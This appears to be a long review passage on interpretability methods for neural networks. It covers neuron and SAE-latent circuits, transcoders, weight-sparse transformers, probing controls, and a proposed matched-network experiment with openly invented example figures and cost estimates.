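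Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by intervening on it. Ablation removes a unit's contribution, either by setting its activation to zero or by fixing it at its average over many inputs (mean ablation). Steering changes the activation to another value, such as twice the original. Mean ablation is usually safer than setting the activation to zero. If a neuron's activation is normally close to 1.6, zeroing it gives later layers an input that never occurred in training, and the resulting damage may have little to do with the information in the neuron.

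### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, test whether a small set of units is enough for a behaviour, which ablating one unit doesn't show. They use two measures from earlier work. Both need a score for the behaviour, such as the difference between the model's logits for "are" and "is". A logit is the number a model gives each possible next token before it converts these numbers to probabilities.

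faithfulness = (score with everything outside the circuit ablated − score with everything ablated) / (score of the intact model − score with everything ablated)

completeness = (score with only the circuit ablated − score with everything ablated) / (score of the intact model − score with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness is better, despite the name. For example, suppose the intact model scores 4.0 and the model with everything ablated scores 0.5. If the circuit alone scores 3.7, its faithfulness is (3.7 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.91. If the model without the circuit scores 0.9, its completeness is (0.9 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.11.

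Both measures are necessary because neurons can be redundant. If either of two neurons is enough for the full score, a circuit with just one of them has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, because the other neuron still produces the full score when the circuit is ablated. If the behaviour needs both neurons, a circuit with just one has a perfect completeness of 0 but also a faithfulness of 0.

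### Neuron circuits for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on four subject-verb agreement tasks. In one, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", but "The secretary near the cars" with "has". The other three use a subject on its own, a subject followed by a relative clause, and a subject inside a relative clause. For each task, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. They estimated how much each unit affected the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, kept the units with the largest effects, and fixed all others at their average values.

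#### The choice of units

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. The paper attributes this to the privileged basis, which neurons have and output coordinates lack. A single neuron can contribute to all 4,096 output coordinates, so it may take thousands of them to represent what one neuron does. Earlier comparisons used MLP outputs as the baseline for SAEs, which made circuits of ordinary units look much larger than they need to be.

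#### The choice of search method

The method of estimating effects also mattered. The researchers first used integrated gradients, which moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value in one sentence of a pair to its value in the other. The method measures the score's sensitivity to a small change at each step, then multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in activation. With this method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents.

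A method called RelP closed the gap. It treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers for a given sentence, so a single backward pass gives an estimate for every neuron. It also halves the credit given to each factor in the multiplication in gated MLPs. If a neuron's value is 3 × 2 = 6, for example, giving both factors full credit would count 12. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The approximation affects only which neurons go into the circuit, since the final test runs on the original model.

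The size of a circuit is therefore an upper limit on how many units the computation needs, and it depends on the search method. A layer can seem to spread a computation over thousands of units when the method is bad at finding the few that matter. Arora and colleagues also found that neurons were competitive with SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and that a wider SAE made little difference.

#### Depth, names and connections

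The highest-scoring neurons were spread fairly evenly across the model's layers, whereas the highest-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two. In the task with "near the cars", the neurons that mattered at the subject were mostly in the middle layers and tracked whether the noun was plural. The neurons that mattered just before the verb were mostly in the last layers and tracked the verb's form.

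Some of these neurons have clear names, such as one in layer 17 that fires on plural nouns in several languages. But one in layer 19 takes negative values on plural subjects in English and positive values, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". A neuron can evidently matter to a small circuit without having a single meaning.

The circuits also aren't small when measured by connections. The researchers had to select about 100,000 connections between the top 1,000 neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness.

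### From Dallas to Austin

A harder case is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires finding the state first. Arora and colleagues traced the neurons behind the answer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They left out 12 neurons that are always active, kept 257 with large effects, and picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

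The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes matched the groups' names. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model answer with the capital of a different state. For most of a set of 50 such questions, steering only one of the "say a capital" neurons changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

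This supports the idea that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin, and that individual neurons can have a large, understandable effect. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because they were easy to interpret, and these make up only 9% of the traced circuit, so the result doesn't show that the other 234 can be named. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

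### Deleting latents at different depths

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks use SAE latents that stand for a single token. They subtracted the contribution of such a latent from the residual stream wherever the latent was active, and measured the change in the logit for its token. As a control, they subtracted the contributions of other latents in the same SAE that had similar strength.

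Deleting the single-token latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than deleting the controls in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE family. Some of this effect comes from how the latents were chosen. Their directions were the ones that most resembled a token's embedding, and Gemma 2 uses the same embeddings to compute logits, so subtracting such a direction is likely to lower that token's logit. But the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases when the controls resembled embeddings about as closely.

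The effect changed with depth:

| Model and SAE family | Change in logit, first quarter of layers | Change in logit, last quarter | Disruption of later layers, first quarter relative to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 7 times |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 16 times |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 4 times |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 7 times |

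Late latents affect the output directly, while early ones mostly affect what later layers do. Early latents cause more disruption, perhaps partly because more layers come after them. The direct effects are also modest. A fall of 0.262 in a logit lowers the odds of the token by about 23%, and a fall of 0.020 lowers them by 2%.

#### Differences between SAE families

The effect of deleting a latent also depends on the SAE. Cho and colleagues measured how often a token stayed within twice its original rank after they deleted its latent. With LlamaScope SAEs, this happened for 96–98% of latents, which suggests that other latents carry much the same information. With GemmaScope SAEs on the Gemma 2 models, it happened for 62–71%.

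The LlamaScope SAEs were for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, so this comparison changes the model as well as the SAE. The comparison within Gemma 3 1B is cleaner, and there the figure was 91% with GemmaScope and 68% with BatchTopK. The activation function alone doesn't explain the differences between SAE families, because two comparisons that varied it gave opposite results. Training data, dictionary width and training procedure remain possible causes. Even when deleting a latent does no harm, the network may still use the information it represents, because the SAE may have split that information among several latents.

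#### Latents that direct attention

A latent can also have an effect that isn't visible in a token's logit. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* examined which latents promote a coherent group of tokens, such as words for "cold". About a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 did, most often in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last.

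Other latents influence the next layer's attention pattern. The paper identified these latents from the weights, deleted them, and compared the effect with that of deleting matched latents. Deleting a latent that concentrates attention on a few targets typically changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as deleting its match. The potential for such effects was strongest in the middle layers, so the network may still use middle-layer latents that have little to do with any particular word.

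### Transcoders

An SAE describes the vectors before or after an MLP, but not how the MLP turns one into the other. A transcoder is a wide, sparse substitute for the MLP itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it this way:

z = ReLU(Ex + c), T(x) = Dz + b

Loss: ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The formulas are nearly those of an SAE, except that x is the MLP's input and the target is the MLP's output.

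This makes it possible to read connections between latents from the weights. Suppose an early latent writes a direction whose dot product with the direction read by a later latent is 0.5. If the early latent is active at strength 4, it directly adds 2 to the later latent's input. The 0.5 stays the same for every text, and only the early latent's activation changes. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the connection passes through all the MLP's nonlinear neurons, so its strength can differ for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates another latent on one text. With SAEs, this doesn't show whether it will do so on other texts, or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

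They tested the method by trying to work out what latents respond to without reading any of the text. One latent in GPT-2 received input from latents for semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets. They guessed that it fires on semicolons within citations such as "(Smith, 1969; Jones, 1984)", and its strongest activations confirmed this.

In another test, GPT-2 had to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only a few units of one MLP, either transcoder latents or neurons, and compared the results. With fewer than 24 units, the latents worked better. But the 24th latent raised the logits of all years equally and sharply reduced performance, and even the whole transcoder didn't match the original MLP. The researchers also selected neurons by how much they varied, not by their estimated effect on the output. Selecting them by estimated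 effect might have required fewer neurons, given how much RelP helped in the agreement tasks.

#### Copies of neurons

Many transcoder latents are copies of neurons already in the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They counted a latent as a copy if its read and write directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, copies accounted for almost none of the latent activity in early layers but over half from the middle of the model onwards.

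The other latents corresponded much less clearly to anything the MLP does. The researchers compared how the outputs of the transcoder and the MLP respond to tiny changes in the input. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. It was about the same for just the latents that copy neurons, but only 0.05 for the rest. Latents that reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder were also mostly copies of neurons.

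Neurons may not be the right units everywhere, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 word pairs, looking for each pair for a unit whose strongest activation was on that pair. They found one among the transcoder's latents for 75.6% of the pairs, but almost never found one among the neurons. This fits earlier evidence that language models store word pairs across several neurons in early layers. But Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the model itself represents each pair as a unit.

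#### Shortcuts across layers

Some transcoders predict the outputs of several later layers at once. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, these can replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps. In the Dallas example, such a transcoder might link Dallas directly to Austin even if the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. The paper demonstrates this kind of replacement in a toy model whose real circuit is known. Such a transcoder could therefore predict outputs well while showing features at the wrong depth or omitting a layer's part in the computation.

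### Networks trained with few connections

Another approach is to train the network itself to have sparse circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero.

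They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that still performed well when all others were held at their average values. Circuits in the sparse models had about 16 times fewer connections than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only a task's circuit severely harmed performance on that task.

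#### A circuit with 12 units

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron fires on either kind of opening mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Both neurons are easy to name, and together they explain how the network solves the task.

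Another circuit counts brackets to decide whether a list is nested and needs two closing brackets. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the circuit should confuse a long nested list with a short flat one. The full network did make this mistake. Dense models of similar ability had the same weakness, which is some evidence that they count brackets in a similar way.

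#### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. At a given model size, sparser weights also make predictions worse. Gao and colleagues struggled to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Even in their models, concepts in the harder tasks were often spread over several units that also had other functions.

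It is also unclear whether the pruned circuits work the way the full network does. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect the network's computations. The search selects for good performance on the task, so it may find a set of units that solves the task in a way the full network doesn't.

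#### Limiting active neurons instead

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons rather than connections. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, allows only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active for each token. Descriptions of its neurons predicted their activity with 87% accuracy on balanced examples, compared with 67% for an equally wide model without the limit.

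Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. Keeping 11 neurons was enough to preserve 95% of that probability, and removing them reduced it to about a fifth. In 14 of 15 more examples, a circuit of 50 or fewer neurons preserved at least 95% of the probability. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

This model's units are known, so it can also be used to test how well an SAE or a transcoder recovers them. At layer 2, the directions that neurons write had an average similarity of 0.71 to their closest match in the transcoder and 0.47 in the SAE. Neither recovered the neurons exactly, even with the correct total number of units and the correct number of active units.

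### What sparse models imply for dense ones

These models show that a network can predict text or code with small, nameable circuits, but not that networks do so without being forced to. Leo Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, notes that sparse weights naturally imply sparse circuits if one treats the neurons and residual coordinates as the features. The small circuits found in such a network are therefore partly a consequence of its design.

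Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of network by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps to translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on when to write a colon had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore has a direction that affects the choice of quotation mark, but the circuit that uses it might still be large.

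Some evidence also suggests that dense networks combine features that sparse networks keep separate. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP to imitate their sparse one, each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. This may show how superposition could arise when a network has fewer neurons than useful features, though the researchers chose the network that the dense MLP had to imitate.

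The best evidence about dense models comes from testing them directly, as in the agreement tasks and the Dallas question. These results show that the causes of a particular choice can be concentrated in a few hundred neurons, even without a bottleneck or sparsity penalty.

### One behaviour at a time

The agreement tests measure only the difference between two logits, so anything that affects both verb forms equally, such as recognising that a verb should come next, cancels out. If an ablated model gives "are" a logit of 5, "is" a logit of 1 and "banana" a logit of 9, the measured difference is still 4. A circuit can therefore be perfectly faithful by this measure while the ablated model's prediction is nonsense.

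Mean ablation can also make a circuit look more self-sufficient than it is. If the averages come from sentences much like those in the test, the ablated neurons still provide what those sentences have in common. Gao and colleagues average over all their training data, which is stricter because it removes more task-specific information.

On broader tasks, Llama 3.1 8B seems to need far more neurons. The critical sparsity that Szatkowski and colleagues measured leaves roughly 6,900 active neurons in each layer, while the agreement circuits have about 200 in the whole model. The two figures come from different tests, but they are easy to reconcile because a sentence requires many choices about grammar, facts, style and spelling, and each can have its own small circuit. If every behaviour used a separate set of 200 neurons, about 2,300 behaviours would account for all the neurons in the model.

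Redundancy makes it harder to tell which units the network uses. If several neurons carry the same information, as may be the case for French in the largest Pythia model, ablating them one at a time would make them all appear unused. A completeness test can reveal such backups, but only for the behaviour and inputs tested.

A unit may also have roles outside the circuit in which it was found. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* cites earlier evidence that components can do different jobs on different inputs, and so tries to interpret individual weights over the whole training distribution. When Gao and colleagues checked the units of the 12-unit circuit for quotation marks on general code, they found that only some kept a single meaning.

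## How to test a given layer

Testing one layer of a small language model thoroughly takes about 430 GPU-hours, which many university groups can afford. Finding out whether bottlenecks matter is harder because it requires networks that differ only in their training task and in whether they have a bottleneck, and no published study quite makes that comparison.

### A procedure for one layer

The steps below are roughly in order of increasing effort. It is best to set all thresholds before starting and use the same ones for every layer. Otherwise, it is easy to find a threshold at which a favoured layer does well.

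1. Choose the site. The residual stream contains everything later layers can read, the attention output contains what one block's attention adds, and the MLP's hidden layer is where single neurons are most likely to mean something. Results from one site often don't hold at another.
2. Measure firing. Record population and lifetime sparseness, then find how many neurons one can set to zero in this layer alone before the model gets worse. This needs no dictionary, so the result can't be an artefact of one.
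3. Fit SAEs of at least two sizes, with three or more seeds each. A latent that turns up in only one run is weak evidence about the network. Rescale the activations first, since Lieberum and colleagues found that their raw size can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Draw the training tokens at random, too. Ghosh and colleagues report that choosing tokens for diversity often raises description scores, which could make one layer look better than another for no good reason.
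4. Compare layers at equal variance explained. The layer that needs fewer active latents to reach the same accuracy has the sparser decomposition.
5. Score names on unseen inputs, because people and language models can find a pattern in almost any set of examples after the fact.
6. Run the controls. Fitting SAEs to a copy of the network with random weights reveals how much of the result requires no learning in the network. SAEs with frozen random parts do the same for learning in the SAE. For single neurons, count the nameable units again after a random rotation, as Bau and colleagues did.
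7. Intervene on the latents or neurons that have passed so far, to find out whether the network uses them.

Testing a latent's name requires carefully chosen negative examples. Korznikov and colleagues tested each description on 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. If a latent responds to French wine, few random passages will mention wine, so even the vague name "food and drink" would do well. Passages about Italian wine and French cheese would show that the name is too broad. Lamsiyah and colleagues count such near misses, or "hard negatives", as stronger evidence for a description than ordinary unseen examples.

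### When variance explained misleads

Comparing layers at equal variance explained can be very misleading if one direction dominates a layer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. This direction comes from massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens.

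Suppose such a direction has 99% of a layer's variance. An SAE that rebuilds it perfectly but misses half of everything else still explains 99.5%. In a layer without a dominant direction, an SAE might explain 90% and look worse, although it captures far more of what distinguishes one text from another. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance and the SAE rebuilds that direction almost exactly, then:

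share missed outside the direction ≈ total share missed / (1 − w)

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. This gap can also vary with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction accounts for much less of the variance at the final layer than at the middle, so SAEs with the same explained-variance score at those two depths may not be equally accurate.

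Their remedy is to remove this direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Without this step, the five worst-affected models had an average of 43.5–48 latents with no match in a second run among the 50 that mattered most for predictions, compared with 19–27 among 50 random latents. Removing the direction raised the share of top latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% across the affected models. Even then, only 44–68% of all latents in the dictionaries had a match, so the dominant direction explains only part of the disagreement between runs.

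### Supervised probes and their trap

An SAE can miss a property that the layer represents. A supervised linear probe can check for this because it can use all of the layer's coordinates. If the probe detects the property but no single latent does, the layer represents the property and the SAE has either missed it or split it across several latents.

A probe may learn the property itself rather than detect it in the layer. For example, a probe for parts of speech could memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It would need only the word's identity from the layer, and that was already in the input.

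Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a remedy. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 as the real parts of speech. If "dog" gets tag 17, it keeps tag 17 in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. They then defined:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

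They tested ELMo, a language model from 2018, along with an untrained network that processed ELMo's word vectors:

| Vectors | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP probe: accuracy | MLP probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

On layer 1, the MLP probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but it also got 92.8% of the random tags right, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the layer. Selectivity also suggests that layer 2 encodes more grammar than layer 1, since word identity is harder to read from layer 2 and the probe must rely more on other information. Accuracy alone would suggest that layer 2 encodes less grammar than layer 1 and hardly more than an untrained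 network.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task's random tags reflects only the probe. A layer that keeps words far apart makes any list of tags easy to learn, so selectivity partly measures the layer. For properties of a whole sequence, researchers can shuffle the labels between sequences instead. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for every layer of small networks trained on tasks such as parity. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at the baseline (50% for parity), while those trained on the real labels reached nearly 100%. Shuffling detects a probe that memorises its training examples, but not one that relies on word identity.

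### Probes on latents compared with ordinary probes

If latents were the network's own variables, we might expect a probe built from a few of them to need less data or cope better with unusual inputs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no data sets, mostly using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each data set, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the candidates improved results on new data. SAE probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 data sets, but adding them slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also didn't help when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced, and SAE probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

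How often SAE probes beat ordinary probes depends heavily on which tokens the ordinary probes can use. SAE probes that read only the last token did better on 2.2% of data sets, and those that read every token did better on 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from all tokens.

SAE probes also often performed worse when the inputs changed. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, one latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English but 0.64 on French translations. The latent can still be named, but "living room" is too broad a name for it.

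These results don't show that the layer lacks sparse features. An ordinary probe can add up any number of directions, so it should do well whether or not the information is sparse. A single latent can even do better. On sentences that a standard grammar data set had probably mislabelled, a latent for ungrammatical text was right considerably more often than an ordinary logistic regression probe trained on the same faulty labels. It makes sense to report the ordinary probe's score next to that of the best single latent, because a small gap means the property has roughly its own latent.

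### Interventions that mislead

Replacing a vector with an edited reconstruction changes two things at once, since it also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change to the original vector:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the original vector, D is the dictionary, and z and z′ are the latents before and after the edit. The edit leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, so the error can't cause the effect.

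Deleting a latent can still do damage unrelated to its meaning. Suppose two latents have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). At strength 5 each, they sum to (6, 0). Deleting the first leaves (3, −4), so the second component changes from 0 to −4. Delisle and Tan think this is why many latents that help rebuild the dominant direction look so important. In four models, removing only the part of a top latent outside that direction reproduced 88–100% of the damage from deleting the whole latent.

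An edit can also change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction with two components, one that tracks a concept but has no connection to the output, and one that affects the output but is normally inactive. Swapping values along this direction changes the model's answer by activating the second component.

A lack of effect after deleting a direction is just as ambiguous. *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". It makes sense to train a new probe on the edited vectors. If the new probe can still read the property, the network may be able to as well.

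### Networks that differ only in task and bottleneck

Running these tests on one network can't show whether a bottleneck is necessary. That requires comparing networks with and without a bottleneck that match in data, size and depth. Images are better than text for this comparison, because each position in a text is already a single token, which even a network with random weights can pass on.

Take a vision transformer with 12 blocks and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, and hide a quarter of the patches in every training picture. One version reconstructs the visible patches, another names the main object, and a third predicts the hidden patches. Each version then comes with three kinds of middle layer between blocks 6 and 7:

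- an ordinary layer of 768 units
- a narrow bottleneck of 32 units
- a sparse bottleneck of 768 units, of which only the 32 largest may be nonzero

That makes nine networks, which differ in size by little more than 1%. The middle layer has to replace the residual stream at that point, because information could flow around the bottleneck if the layer only added to the stream. Everything else should stay the same, including normalization. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) found that adding batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity during training, greatly reduced the number of nameable units in an image classifier but left its accuracy almost unchanged.

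A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours has 768 numbers, so the reconstructing network without a bottleneck can copy its input. Including this network in the experiment separates the effect of reconstruction from that of compression.

Researchers would train each network twice from different random weights, then apply the procedure after blocks 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, using only the visible patches. The vectors after blocks 6 and 8 lie on either side of the bottleneck.

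### The closest published studies

Zhou and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the training task. They compared networks, mostly AlexNets, trained to classify objects or scenes with a dozen trained on tasks that need no labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles, adding colour or predicting sound, and one with random weights. The classifiers had more units that detect objects. The others had few of these but many that detect textures. The network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input. But the training data differed between tasks, and the comparison covered only single units in the last convolutional layer.

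*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers depth better because it fitted SAEs to the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers: a classifier, a network trained on unlabelled images (DINOv2), and CLIP, which matches images with captions. But these networks learned from different data, and none reconstructs its input through a bottleneck.

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models with 17 million to 1 billion weights on the same data in the same order. One model in each pair fills in missing words and the other predicts the next word. The two models also differ in whether attention can use later words, and neither has a bottleneck. Fitting SAEs to these pairs would take little compute and would help test whether the type of prediction matters.

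### A worked example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. A latent passes if it appears in at least two of three SAE runs and its name predicts its activity on unseen pictures with 80% precision. The last column shows the share of the trained network's passing latents whose deletion changes the output more than deleting a matched latent does.

| Network | Block | Active latents at 90% of variance | Passing, trained | Passing, random weights | With an effect |
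|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, ordinary middle layer | 2 | 20 | 30% | 24% | 50% |
| Classifier, ordinary middle layer | 6 | 45 | 36% | 8% | 62% |
| Classifier, narrow bottleneck | 6 | 50 | 31% | 9% | 58% |
| Reconstruction, sparse bottleneck | 6 | 40 | 39% | 8% | 60% |
| Reconstruction, ordinary middle layer | 6 | 30 | 12% | 9% | 10% |

Block 2 of the classifier has the sparsest decomposition, but most of its passing latents don't depend on training. Training raises the share of latents that pass by only 6 percentage points there, compared with 28 at block 6. The increase is 3 points in the network that can copy its input, so learning to reconstruct the input adds few passing latents by itself.

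The classifier gains 22 points with a narrow bottleneck and 28 without one. If retraining a network typically moves its gain by 5 points, the 6-point difference is too small to show that the bottleneck lowers the gain. The 28-point gain is far larger than that variation and would count against the view that features need a bottleneck. The weak result at block 2 would count against the view that learned features occur at every depth.

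### What each answer predicts

| Answer | Trained networks | Random-weights control | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features arise only where training forces them | Many passing latents in networks with a bottleneck, few in the others | Few in all networks | Deletions matter only in networks with a bottleneck |
| They arise at every depth of ordinary networks | Many at all six depths, at least in the networks that classify or predict | Far fewer than in the trained network at every depth | Deletions matter at every depth |
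| They arise in some layers or some senses | Many at certain depths only, or sparse directions without sparse firing | A clear gap only at those depths | Deletions matter only at those depths, or circuits remain large |
| The tool puts them there | Similar numbers in every network at every depth | About as many as in the trained network | Deletions matter no more than with a partly random SAE |

Some outcomes would leave the question open:

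- The trained and random networks have equally many passing latents, but deletions in the trained one change its output. The latents might then reflect structure in the pictures that the network preserves and uses without having learned to create it.
- The order of the networks changes with the type or size of SAE. The comparison would then say more about the SAEs than about the layers.
- The networks with bottlenecks are much worse at their tasks. Any lack of features could be due to poor learning in general.
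- Hardly any latents pass anywhere. The layers might lack sparse features, or the SAEs might have missed them. Adding 100 known sparse directions to the vectors would help to tell these apart. If the SAEs recover 90 of them, the negative result means something, but if they recover 10, it doesn't.

### What it would cost

Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train an SAE on 500 million tokens. Two sizes, three seeds and three levels of sparsity make 18 SAEs for a layer, and the random-weights control doubles that to 36. Training them all would take about 432 GPU-hours, which costs under $900 at $2 an hour.

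The matched-network experiment has 18 trained networks and would need at least nine random ones. Training 18 SAEs at each of six depths in every network would make 2,916 SAEs for the residual stream, somewhat more than the 2,000 or so in Gemma Scope. But the vectors are a third as wide as those of Gemma 2 2B and the dictionaries could be a third as large, so each SAE should take about a ninth of the computation, for a total of roughly 3,900 GPU-hours. Adding the attention output and the MLP's hidden layer, which is four times as wide as the residual stream, would bring the total to about 23,000.

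The networks themselves should cost less to train. Weller and colleagues spent about six days on four H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, on the main training phase of their smallest model. The image networks would be larger than that model but need far less data, so allowing the same GPU time for each of the 18 seems generous and adds about 10,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the whole study would cost around $70,000, plus the cost of naming latents and running the SAEs with frozen parts.

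Large language models would require far more storage. For Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes to store eight billion vectors from a single site in a single layer.
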